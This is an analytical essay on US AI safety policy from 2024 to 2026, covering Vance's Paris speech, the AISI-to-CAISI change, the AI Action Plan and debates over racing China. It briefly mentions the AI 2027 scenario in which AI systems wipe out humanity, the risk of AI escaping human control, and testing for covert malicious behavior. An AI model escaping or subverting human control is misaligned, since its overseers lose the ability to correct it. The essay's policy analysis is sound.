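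Congress's own advisers pushed in the opposite direction. On November 19, 2024, all 12 members of the bipartisan U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which made 32 recommendations. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating for the industry's supplies. DX is the Pentagon's highest priority rating and moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. It draws on the Defense Production Act, the same law behind Biden's reporting rule.

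The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that some technologies favor whoever develops them first, and that a lead in them will shift the balance of power. The chapter's key findings put the United States ahead in chips, computing and AI models, and report no Chinese crash program for general AI. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on the AI race, called the evidence "threadbare", and on this point the criticism seems fair. The commission's recommendation for a U.S. program also includes no call for safety tests or safeguards, even though the system would, by the commission's own definition, outthink everyone. Congress did not create the program, but Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners in February 2025, reported a broad appetite in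 both parties for outcompeting China.

### Chips, talks and the nuclear statement

The administration's most burdensome measures were aimed at winning the AI race. In October 2022 it cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, citing their use by the Chinese military, especially in work on weapons of mass destruction. According to CSIS, some allies found this reason insufficient to justify reversing 25 years of trade policy. CSIS analysts think the memorandum finally gave a fuller one, the strategic importance of frontier AI itself. Commerce tightened the chip limits again in December 2024. A month later it issued a worldwide licensing system, which Sullivan had previewed in his speech, for advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models.

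Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open a dialogue on AI risk. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for what Sullivan called a "candid and constructive" first conversation, but they held no second round before Biden left office. China also co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, which the UN General Assembly passed unanimously. Brookings noted in mid-2024 that critics at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, thought working with China on AI strengthened an adversary.

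The clearest result came in Lima on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A machine that started a nuclear war would endanger everyone, so the United States was making a commitment with its main rival on behalf of humanity. The commitment also required little of the United States, which already had such a policy and had written it into the framework three weeks earlier. The two leaders set up no means of checking compliance, and neither gave up a weapon or slowed an AI program.

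### Parting words, and a dispute over the memorandum

In his farewell address on January 15, 2025, Biden called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time. He said it had to be safe and good for all humankind, and that America, not China, had to lead its development. Two days earlier, Sullivan was asked to name the greatest threat to national security. He passed over China and Russia as easy answers and chose the speed of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*. He said AI would work either for the country or against it, and that "we have to stay ahead". Later that year, out of office, he sorted AI's risks and opportunities into four groups on a podcast, one of them existential, according to 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin’s AI Policy approach*. His launch speech had no such category, which may reflect what he thought officers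 needed to hear more than what he believed.

Readers disagreed about how the memorandum affected safety work. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, welcomed it as proof that the administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously. Miller and Lennett (2024), in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests*, quoted the administration's stated purpose, which was to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI". On that reading, testing now served the agencies that wanted the technology.

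The opposing argument is that a security rationale could survive a change of party. Brookings had predicted that a second Trump administration would still pay attention to extreme harms, such as those from biotechnology, but care less about civil rights. Trump left the memorandum in place when he revoked the 2023 order, though he issued his own national security directive in June 2026. The move into the security agencies was also only partial. AISI stayed in the Commerce Department, while the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department took the classified tests that a civilian office could not easily run.

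The protection was strongest for work on weapons and cyberattacks, work that any administration would want. Research on keeping control of AI was less protected, because Sullivan had justified safety by the speed it would bring, and nobody had said what the government should do if a test gave it a reason to stop.

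## The repeal of Biden's order and Vance's speech in Paris

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was item 59 of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists the revoked directives chronologically. Trump's introduction attacks diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. He gave a reason in a later order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

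The repeal ended the duty to report large training runs and red-team test results, which had been the federal government's main requirement of AI developers on catastrophic risk. AISI, which the order had not created, stayed open. Trump also kept some of Biden's other AI measures. His list of repealed orders includes one that Biden signed on January 16 but omits Biden's January 14 order on building AI infrastructure. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* shows that Trump left that order in force until July. He told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days, and the 2024 memorandum on AI survived. In March he wrote to the Speaker of the House to confirm that the national emergency over cyberattacks, which Biden's AI order had dealt with in part, remained in effect. An omission from such a long list could be an oversight, but Trump fairly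 consistently kept measures for building AI and defending the country against hackers while dropping the demands on developers.

Three days later Trump signed a new order, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is less than two pages long. It replaced Biden's eight guiding principles with a single policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump's order uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order, and the only fault in AI systems it mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

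The new order gave three White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan and the budget office 60 days to revise, but not withdraw, two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Officials also had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI. Safety work could therefore continue if officials could defend it as useful to American leadership. The order left AISI's future undecided for more than four months.

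### What Vance argued

On February 11, Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted an optimistic meeting about innovation and investment, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), and Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that the summits were becoming "less and less about safety". Vance went further than his hosts, opening his speech by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025), he made a point of distancing himself from Bletchley and from Kamala Harris's London speech, in which she had tried to broaden the meaning of safety.

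The transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) covers about fifteen minutes. Vance announced four main points, on American leadership, regulation, free speech and jobs. His case against putting safety first cuts across them, and it goes roughly like this:

1. AI is chiefly an opportunity, a new industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine.
2. Heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it is taking off.
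3. The people who most want strict rules are very often established companies that the rules would protect from competitors.
4. Hostile governments steal AI and use it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence.
5. Governments should therefore concentrate on building.

The best-known line in Vance's speech comes from a passage about electricity. He had just complained that America's friends were closing their industries and driving reliable power off their grids while AI companies needed both power and chips. He then said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. In context, the line is partly about European energy policy, though he could have made that point without mentioning safety.

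Vance briefly addressed safety near the end of his speech. He said his argument did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", but "focus matters", and the focus now had to be on opportunity. He did not say which concerns should remain or who should deal with them.

### How well the premises hold up

Hardly anyone in Paris would have denied that AI might matter as much as steam, but that does not show that its dangers are small. Steam is also an awkward example, because boilers exploded. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after explosions had killed hundreds of passengers, and steam power continued to spread under regulation.

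*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, praises the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try out a technology without first proving it harmless. Vance's supporters can cite the history of boilers in favor of this principle, since lawmakers learned which boiler rules they needed by watching boilers fail. That is a good way to make rules when a society can survive its mistakes. The people who signed the 2023 extinction statement believe that AI's worst mistake would not be survivable. This belief, which Vance did not address, divides them from him much more than any disagreement about how useful AI is.

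Vance's evidence that rules stifle innovation was European internet law. He said that small firms face endless compliance costs under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and that some block European users to avoid them. This is a fair complaint, but the GDPR governs personal data, and the other law he criticized, the Digital Services Act, governs online content. Neither resembles a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Biden's reporting rule had already exempted "the startups and the grad students" whom Vance promised to protect. After the rule had been in force for almost fifteen months, Vance could still call the United States the leader in AI.

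Business groups worry more about the growing number of rules. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warned that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were moving toward European-style AI laws, and that a patchwork of state rules could leave the country behind its competitors. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, partly agreed. She told the summit that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", but also promised to cut red tape, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. Vance's premise is therefore reasonably strong against broad laws that reach thousands of firms but weak against narrow duties on a handful of laboratories, and he did not distinguish between the two.

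Vance's suspicion of incumbents repeats the charge that Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng had made in 2023. He framed it as a question that officials ought to ask when a massive company comes to them wanting safety regulation. The question is a good one, but the answer cannot settle whether a rule is wise. A rule can help a large company and also prevent a disaster, and many of the people asking for rules were academics with nothing to sell. Officials who distrust incumbents that ask for rules should also be at least as wary of incumbents that oppose them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was at the same summit and told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more". A supporter of Vance could reply that Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency less than two years earlier, and that the company was following its interests both times. That seems right, and it is a reason to judge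 the rules without relying on the companies' word.

Vance did not name China in his warning about hostile governments, an omission the conservative Daily Signal noted with approval in *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025). He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from gaining capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Of his four premises, this one has the most support across parties, since Biden's officials had written much the same into the 2024 memorandum. But it is hard to reconcile with the second. To guard their models against foreign spies, companies need secure computers, vetted staff and probably some government inspection, all of which slow them down. Building faster without that protection would leave more for a rival to steal.

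R Street responds that slowing down also carries a security risk, because autocratic governments will fill the gap if regulation holds back Western companies. Weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled Washington with a cheap and capable model. R Street's argument supports building quickly, but it does not show that the United States should build without testing. AISI's tests of Claude and o1 had not delayed either company's release.

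The four premises support Vance's conclusion only with a fifth, that attention to safety takes something away from building. He came closest to saying this when he said "Focus matters." It is probably true of a president's time or a summit's agenda. It is much less plausible for the work itself, because the engineers who test models for biological risks are not the people who build power plants.

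### What he left out

Vance warned about censorship, biased models, stolen technology, foreign surveillance and propaganda, and cheap equipment that gives an authoritarian state access to another country's networks. He did not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons, or AI systems that escape human control.

Vance was willing to argue against a fear he thought mistaken. When he discussed jobs, he said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who worried about it were missing the point. This was a bold promise. In The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), Nathaniel Persily of Stanford remarked that no country yet seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on workers. Vance didn't argue against the fear of losing control of AI, either by calling it science fiction or by saying that engineers would solve it.

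Vance closed with a story about a saber he had held the day before, which had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but great tools for liberty in the right ones, and compared them with AI. The comparison fits misuse but not loss of control, because a saber cannot act on its own.

Others at the summit did raise the subject. Pierre Vandier, the French admiral in charge of modernizing NATO's forces, said that people would one day have to "find ways to control AI or else we will lose control of everything". Vance's speech lasted only fifteen minutes, so it had to leave things out, and the hosts had not asked him to talk about extinction. His silence shows what he thought foreign governments should hear from the new administration, but it is weak evidence of what he believed.

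### The declaration

The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which more than 60 countries, including China, accepted. The refusal is poor evidence that the administration rejected AI safety, because the declaration also covered other subjects. In the passages quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the signatories promise AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but they also call for smaller digital divides, gender equality, linguistic diversity and sustainability for the planet. The administration had just attacked diversity programs and climate policy, so it had plenty of reasons to refuse that were unrelated to catastrophic risk.

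Britain, which had organized the Bletchley summit, did not sign either, Stancy (2025) reported for Fox News in *'Deregulatory flavor'*. A British government spokesperson complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security. That same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Richards took the change as a sign that other countries were following Vance, although the British institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities.

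The United States gave up a shared public position with China on AI. Both countries had signed the warning at Bletchley. China also signed the joint statement in Paris, but the United States did not.

### The interview in Rome

Three months later Vance did discuss loss of control. He was in Rome for the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV, and the *New York Times* columnist Douthat interviewed him at the US Embassy to the Vatican for *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*. Most of the interview concerned religion, immigration and the courts. But Douthat had recently interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who left after losing confidence in the company's commitment to safety. That podcast episode, *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), covered *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues in which American and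 Chinese developers race to hand over AI research to AI itself. In one of its two endings, the leading American company continues racing and its systems wipe out humanity, while in the other the company slows down in time.

Vance said he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

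One reading is that the race framing completely displaced the humanity framing, since Vance responded to a scenario about human extinction by worrying that the United States would fall behind China. This closely resembles what Nathan Sears's theory predicts, with fear of the rival outweighing fear of the technology. A more generous reading is that Vance did not dismiss the idea of a pause, even though American officials had spent a decade treating every new technology as a contest with China. He named the practical obstacle that serious advocates of a pause also recognize, which is that neither country can easily tell whether the other has stopped.

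The generous reading better describes what Vance understood. He had plainly grasped the danger, which nobody could have known from the Paris speech. But his answer is not a useful guide to policy unless somebody tries to find out whether China would pause. In Paris he had told allies that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". He was talking about buying their cameras and telecom equipment, which is different from a verified agreement to stop training dangerous models. Still, someone who holds both views will need a lot of persuading before negotiating such an agreement.

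Vance's public tone grew warier over the following year. In September 2026 he told a Christian podcaster that there was "weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). Axios linked the remark to his unease about treating AI as a person, a different worry from the one Douthat had asked about.

### From AISI to CAISI

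On June 3, 2025, about two weeks after the interview came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Accounts differed on whether this closed the institute or only renamed it. The Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described Trump as closing the institute. Writing for an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, MacKenzie described the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

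In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. He said that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although the U.S. AI Safety Institute had never had the power to limit anyone. In the next sentence, he promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, called this "somewhat contradictory" and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

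The center's list of tasks is a better guide than the speeches, and it supports MacKenzie's view. CAISI stayed inside NIST and remained the industry's main government contact for testing. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers, which the administration built on when it returned to testing in 2026. It was also to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These were the main misuse dangers that Biden had assigned to AISI in 2024, and the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies were still supposed to help.

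Lutnick also gave the center, which Biden had founded to test models for safety, new work prompted by the race with China. It would compare American and adversary systems, track how widely other countries adopted foreign AI, and search adversaries' models for back doors. It was also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which Vance had complained about in Paris.

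Lutnick's list cut back most on loss of control, omitting the memorandum's checks on autonomous behavior and on models that build other dangerous models. The words "such as" let the center test for other risks, but "demonstrable" is a hard standard to meet for a danger that people want to catch before it first happens. The closest item is an instruction to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but it applies to adversaries' AI systems, while Biden's 2023 definition also covered American models.

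## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

In January 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan. The White House published it on July 23 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The stated reason is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

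Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They compared the AI contest to the space race. The comparison is odd because the Moon landing was a clear endpoint, whereas a country with the largest AI ecosystem has to keep defending its lead. A government that measures victory by the size of its ecosystem may never feel safe enough to slow down.

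In the plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio mostly wanted the world to run on American chips, models and software. They did not make reaching artificial general intelligence first a goal, although the U.S.-China commission had asked for a Manhattan Project to build it. Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) criticizes that omission.

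Their plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, open models, worker training, and government and military use of AI. The second covers infrastructure such as data centers, the power grid and chip factories. The third, on diplomacy and security, combines exports to allies with tighter controls on what reaches rivals. The White House counted more than 90 actions in the plan. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research organization, counts 103 and finds that by late August 2026 agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and begun nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public sources.

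Three of the plan's 30 headings deal directly with grave danger: research on understanding and controlling AI, tests of frontier models, and biosecurity. Together they contain ten of the 103 recommendations, and one of the ten appears twice, word for word.

### Research on control

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, control research looks for ways to limit what a misbehaving system can do, and robustness research tries to make systems withstand unusual or hostile inputs. All three could help prevent loss of control. Although the Action Plan is about building AI faster, it acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer.

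The AI Action Plan gives a narrower reason for the research, however. Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake", so better science would let the government use AI more fully. The people in danger are presumably soldiers and anyone else whose life depends on a system working as intended. The plan does not discuss a system that escapes everyone's control.

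The plan assigned the program to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the AI security think tank IAPS, welcomed the program and wanted it to cover subjects that industry neglects, such as how several AI agents behave together. The conservative American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) still lists interpretability among the federal plan's "high-stakes gaps". That seems a little harsh, since the federal plan has a section on interpretability, but the section only funds and encourages research and doesn't require developers to understand a model before releasing it.

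The Wilson Center audit is detailed enough to cover an apprenticeship website, but it does not mention the DARPA program. This is mild evidence that little had happened after a year, since DARPA usually advertises its programs to find researchers, though some of the work may be secret.

### Tests of frontier models

The plan's section on frontier models describes threats to the United States from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It adds that because American models are ahead, their dangerous capabilities today are probably ones that foreign adversaries will have soon. This is a good argument for testing, and it should appeal to people who care only about the AI race. Caleb Withers, one of the researchers who annotated the plan for the Center for a New American Security in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), singled it out for praise.

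CAISI was to lead the tests "in partnership with" developers, so companies could still decline. It was also to examine adversaries' models for back doors, compare those models with American ones, and check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

Agencies carried out this part of the plan most visibly. The Wilson Center lists CAISI's published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and its preliminary study, with Britain's AI Security Institute, of what a third, Kimi K3, could do in cyberattacks. CAISI may also have tested American models, since developers who volunteer for tests often want the results kept private. But the public work served the AI race at least as much as safety, and the auditors found no public record of agencies using the findings in their decisions.

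Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security seemed prescient by its first anniversary, but that the White House's response to security problems had departed from the plan.

### Biosecurity

The biosecurity section focuses less on the United States than the other two sections do. In it, the AI Action Plan warns that AI could help "malicious actors" make harmful pathogens, without specifying which country's citizens would die. It also calls for other countries to adopt the same protections.

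Their main remedy is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The plan would extend Biden's rule for life-science grantees to every institution with federal research money, and enforce it instead of relying on the companies' word. The White House science office, which Kratsios ran, was to set up a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers. Sharing matters because a careful attacker could buy harmless-looking fragments from several sellers and join them later. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* discusses a shared database that would help catch such split orders, but adds that Congress would probably have to pay for it.

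This was stronger on paper than Biden's policy, but the Wilson Center found no new government-wide enforcement system and no information-sharing arrangement after 13 months. A 2024 screening framework still applied to federally funded research, though in May 2025 Trump had ordered it revised within 90 days.

Sam Howell of CNAS welcomed the section, then asked for closer monitoring of China's work on AI and biology in case it led to new weapons. The request is reasonable, but it also shows how quickly discussion can shift from a danger that all countries share to a danger from one of them.

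### What "safety" means in official texts

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, published in January 2026, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang tried to measure such differences in wording. They collected official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China covering 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

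They moved a window 15 terms wide through each collection and counted how often two terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the first term, P(y) the share that contain the second, and P(x, y) the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together about as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

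In the US texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), and much less with "security" (0.154). In the EU texts, it was most closely associated with "health" (0.517), followed by "security" (0.319). Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and that word was most closely associated with "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that Americans treat safety as an engineering property, meaning how well a system works under stress. If so, governments that all promise "AI safety" may be promising different things.

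The American finding is much weaker than its almost perfect match with the Action Plan's section on interpretability suggests. A term that occurs once in a text falls inside 15 successive windows as the window moves past it. In the study's tables, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall inside 15 windows in the US collection, so each word seems to occur there only once. The main American result may therefore rest on a single passage. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the US collection, compared with 154 times in the EU texts.

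The choice of texts also means that the study offers little evidence of how Trump's officials talk. The only American document Guo and Zhang name is an order that Trump revoked. The most frequent term in the US tables is "automated system", with 209 uses. That is the language of civil rights and consumer protection, and it was the standard phrase in Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The same tables better support the finding that American texts separate "safety" from "security" more than European texts do, because both words appear often enough to count. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts record what governments intend, and that enforcement may differ.

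### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

The administration argues that leading the AI race is the best protection. In the White House (2025) launch statement, Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" and said America had to remain dominant to protect its economic and national security. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) likewise describes the plan as treating dominance as the foundation of security. The argument has force because the leading country meets new dangers first and can prepare for them. It can also deny chips to its enemies and set standards that others follow. Rules that bind only American companies also will not stop Chinese ones.

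In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation will not achieve it. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained by moving faster helps national security more than removing any risk through oversight would. He argues that this belief holds only if the lead in AI lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and arriving first without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

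Abiri thinks the American lead fades too fast. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and nearly 12 times as much private investment. Methods spread through published research, downloadable models, theft and people changing jobs, and copying is cheaper than inventing. However, votes on chatbot answers are a rough guide, because two models can be equally pleasant to talk to even if only one can do a week of programming or find flaws in a bank's software.

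The second part of his argument is about delay. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Sacks wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". Sacks was wrong about China. Abiri points out that it has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that regulators there held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months. But the example also weakens Abiri's case, because six months is a long delay in a race where the leader may be only months ahead. Abiri's other examples have the same problem. The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set up fees and deadlines, which shows that regulators can get faster, but AI companies would still not consider ten months fast.

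He could answer that losing six months of a lead that was going to disappear anyway matters little. That depends on what a country could do in those six months. Even a short lead would be valuable if the country could use a new model to find and repair weaknesses in its power grid before an enemy had a similar model. This is the best version of the administration's argument, but it supports testing models early and sharing the results with defenders, because a lead that nobody uses for defense only makes the danger arrive sooner.

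Abiri then considers whether an unregulated race makes a country safer, over three periods. In the near term he expects cyberattacks and automated propaganda, which become easier when nobody has to trace or disclose what AI produces. In the medium term he worries about biological weapons. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a model that helps make such weapons would help terrorists in every country. In the long term he expects governments to deploy general AI before they can control it, because each fears that a rival is about to. When one country drops its safeguards, its rival has a reason to do the same, and both end up with the same dangerous systems and less protection. The article's title plays on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side could survive a nuclear war.

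The long-term part is the most speculative, but the administration's case is also weakest there. A lead in AI does little to protect against loss of control unless the leader uses it to do safety work. The plan has a program for that work, but it is the one program the Wilson Center does not mention. The plan handles biology and cyberattacks better than the doctrine Abiri describes, because it keeps government testing and calls for stricter DNA screening.

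The administration did not always put the AI race with China first. Shortly before releasing the plan, it reversed its policy and let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China. Geoff Gertz of CNAS wrote that many allies now wondered what the American strategy on chips was. That December, Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### The United Nations and New Delhi

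In the plan, the White House complained that too many international bodies had proposed burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies shape their standards. It told diplomats to push for rules that favored innovation and American values. Michael Depp of CNAS thought this was mostly a change of tone, since Washington had long opposed binding UN rules on AI and had proposed some vague codes of its own.

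Trump sounded quite different when he addressed the UN General Assembly on September 23, 2025. He warned that many countries were continuing very risky research on biological weapons and man-made pathogens. He promised to lead an international effort to prevent a disaster by enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He also said AI could be one of the great things ever but could be dangerous too.

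Trump was describing a threat to humanity, but mainly from disease, and he presented AI as part of the solution. The proposal was ambitious because the convention has never had a system of inspections, and the United States rejected a draft of one in 2001. Trump didn't explain how AI would detect a hidden weapons laboratory, or what would happen to a country that failed the check.

The next day, at a Security Council debate on AI, Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The two speeches do not quite contradict each other, because a government can want international checks on biological weapons and none on AI. But the position is hard to defend if the plan is right that AI could help people make pathogens, because checks on biological weapons that leave out the most capable AI models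 would miss part of the problem.

Rivalry with China probably explains some of the refusal. Three days after the Action Plan appeared, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and American officials did not want to join an institution designed by Beijing. The United States also opposed milder projects. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, to appoint a scientific panel on AI that would assess evidence but have no power over anyone.

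Later that month Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi, the successor to the one in Paris where Vance had spoken. He again rejected global governance and offered other countries American technology to build on. Even so, the United States joined China and dozens of other countries in endorsing the summit's declaration. The declaration was voluntary, which evidently made it acceptable to officials who had refused to sign in Paris.

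### Sacks on the "doomers"

At home, Sacks made the most direct attack on the fear of extinction. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He described these narratives as predictions of a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave every competitor behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models were close in performance, kept overtaking one another and had different strengths. He argued that competition would keep power spread among many companies, and that people would still have to give the models their tasks and check the results.

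Unlike Vance's remarks in Paris, this argument has a testable premise. It counts against one scenario, in which a single laboratory suddenly pulls far ahead of the others. But models can all become dangerous while staying similarly capable, and several companies could each lose control of one. Misuse also gets harder to prevent as more companies build frontier models. And the summer of 2025 was early to declare a prediction about the coming years false.

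The argument is also a problem for the Action Plan. Sacks was reassured that no company could stay far ahead for long, and Abiri uses the same kind of evidence to argue that no country can. If they are right, "global dominance" may be impossible. A supporter of the plan could reply that chips, data centers and customers are harder to copy than models, which may be why the plan emphasizes exports and infrastructure so heavily.

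In October, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about being afraid of what AI was becoming, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed Anthropic for much of the new state regulation.

### The order against state laws

The Action Plan was fairly restrained about state regulation. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, but also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. Congress had just dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS read the funding threat as an attempt to get a similar result. He expected the money at stake to grow as the government used more AI.

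On December 11, 2025, Trump went further and ordered the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also ordered the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, according to the Wilson Center. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws.

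Trump had to ask Congress to override state AI laws because an executive order cannot cancel a state law; only Congress or the courts can. His order called for a bill that would exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. It did not call for exempting laws on catastrophic risk, although California had passed one in September. That law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic dangers and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law about a week after Trump's order.

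There is a good case for handling such dangers nationally, because pathogens cross state lines and a company with one model should not have to satisfy 50 legislatures. But that case assumes that a national rule exists or is coming. Trump had revoked the federal reporting requirement on his first day in office, and the Action Plan replaced it with voluntary tests.

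## Claude Mythos and the return of government testing in 2026

David Sacks, who had attacked "doomers" in 2025 while serving as Trump's AI adviser, left that job in March 2026 for a seat on the president's science and technology council. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, described the exit as forced. The administration had lost its main advocate for leaving AI companies alone just before it needed to decide what to do about one of their models.

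The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and could do much of this without human help. In early April, Anthropic released it only to a limited group of companies because it feared misuse. Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, warned that the country was not ready for it (Walden, 2026, in *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready*).

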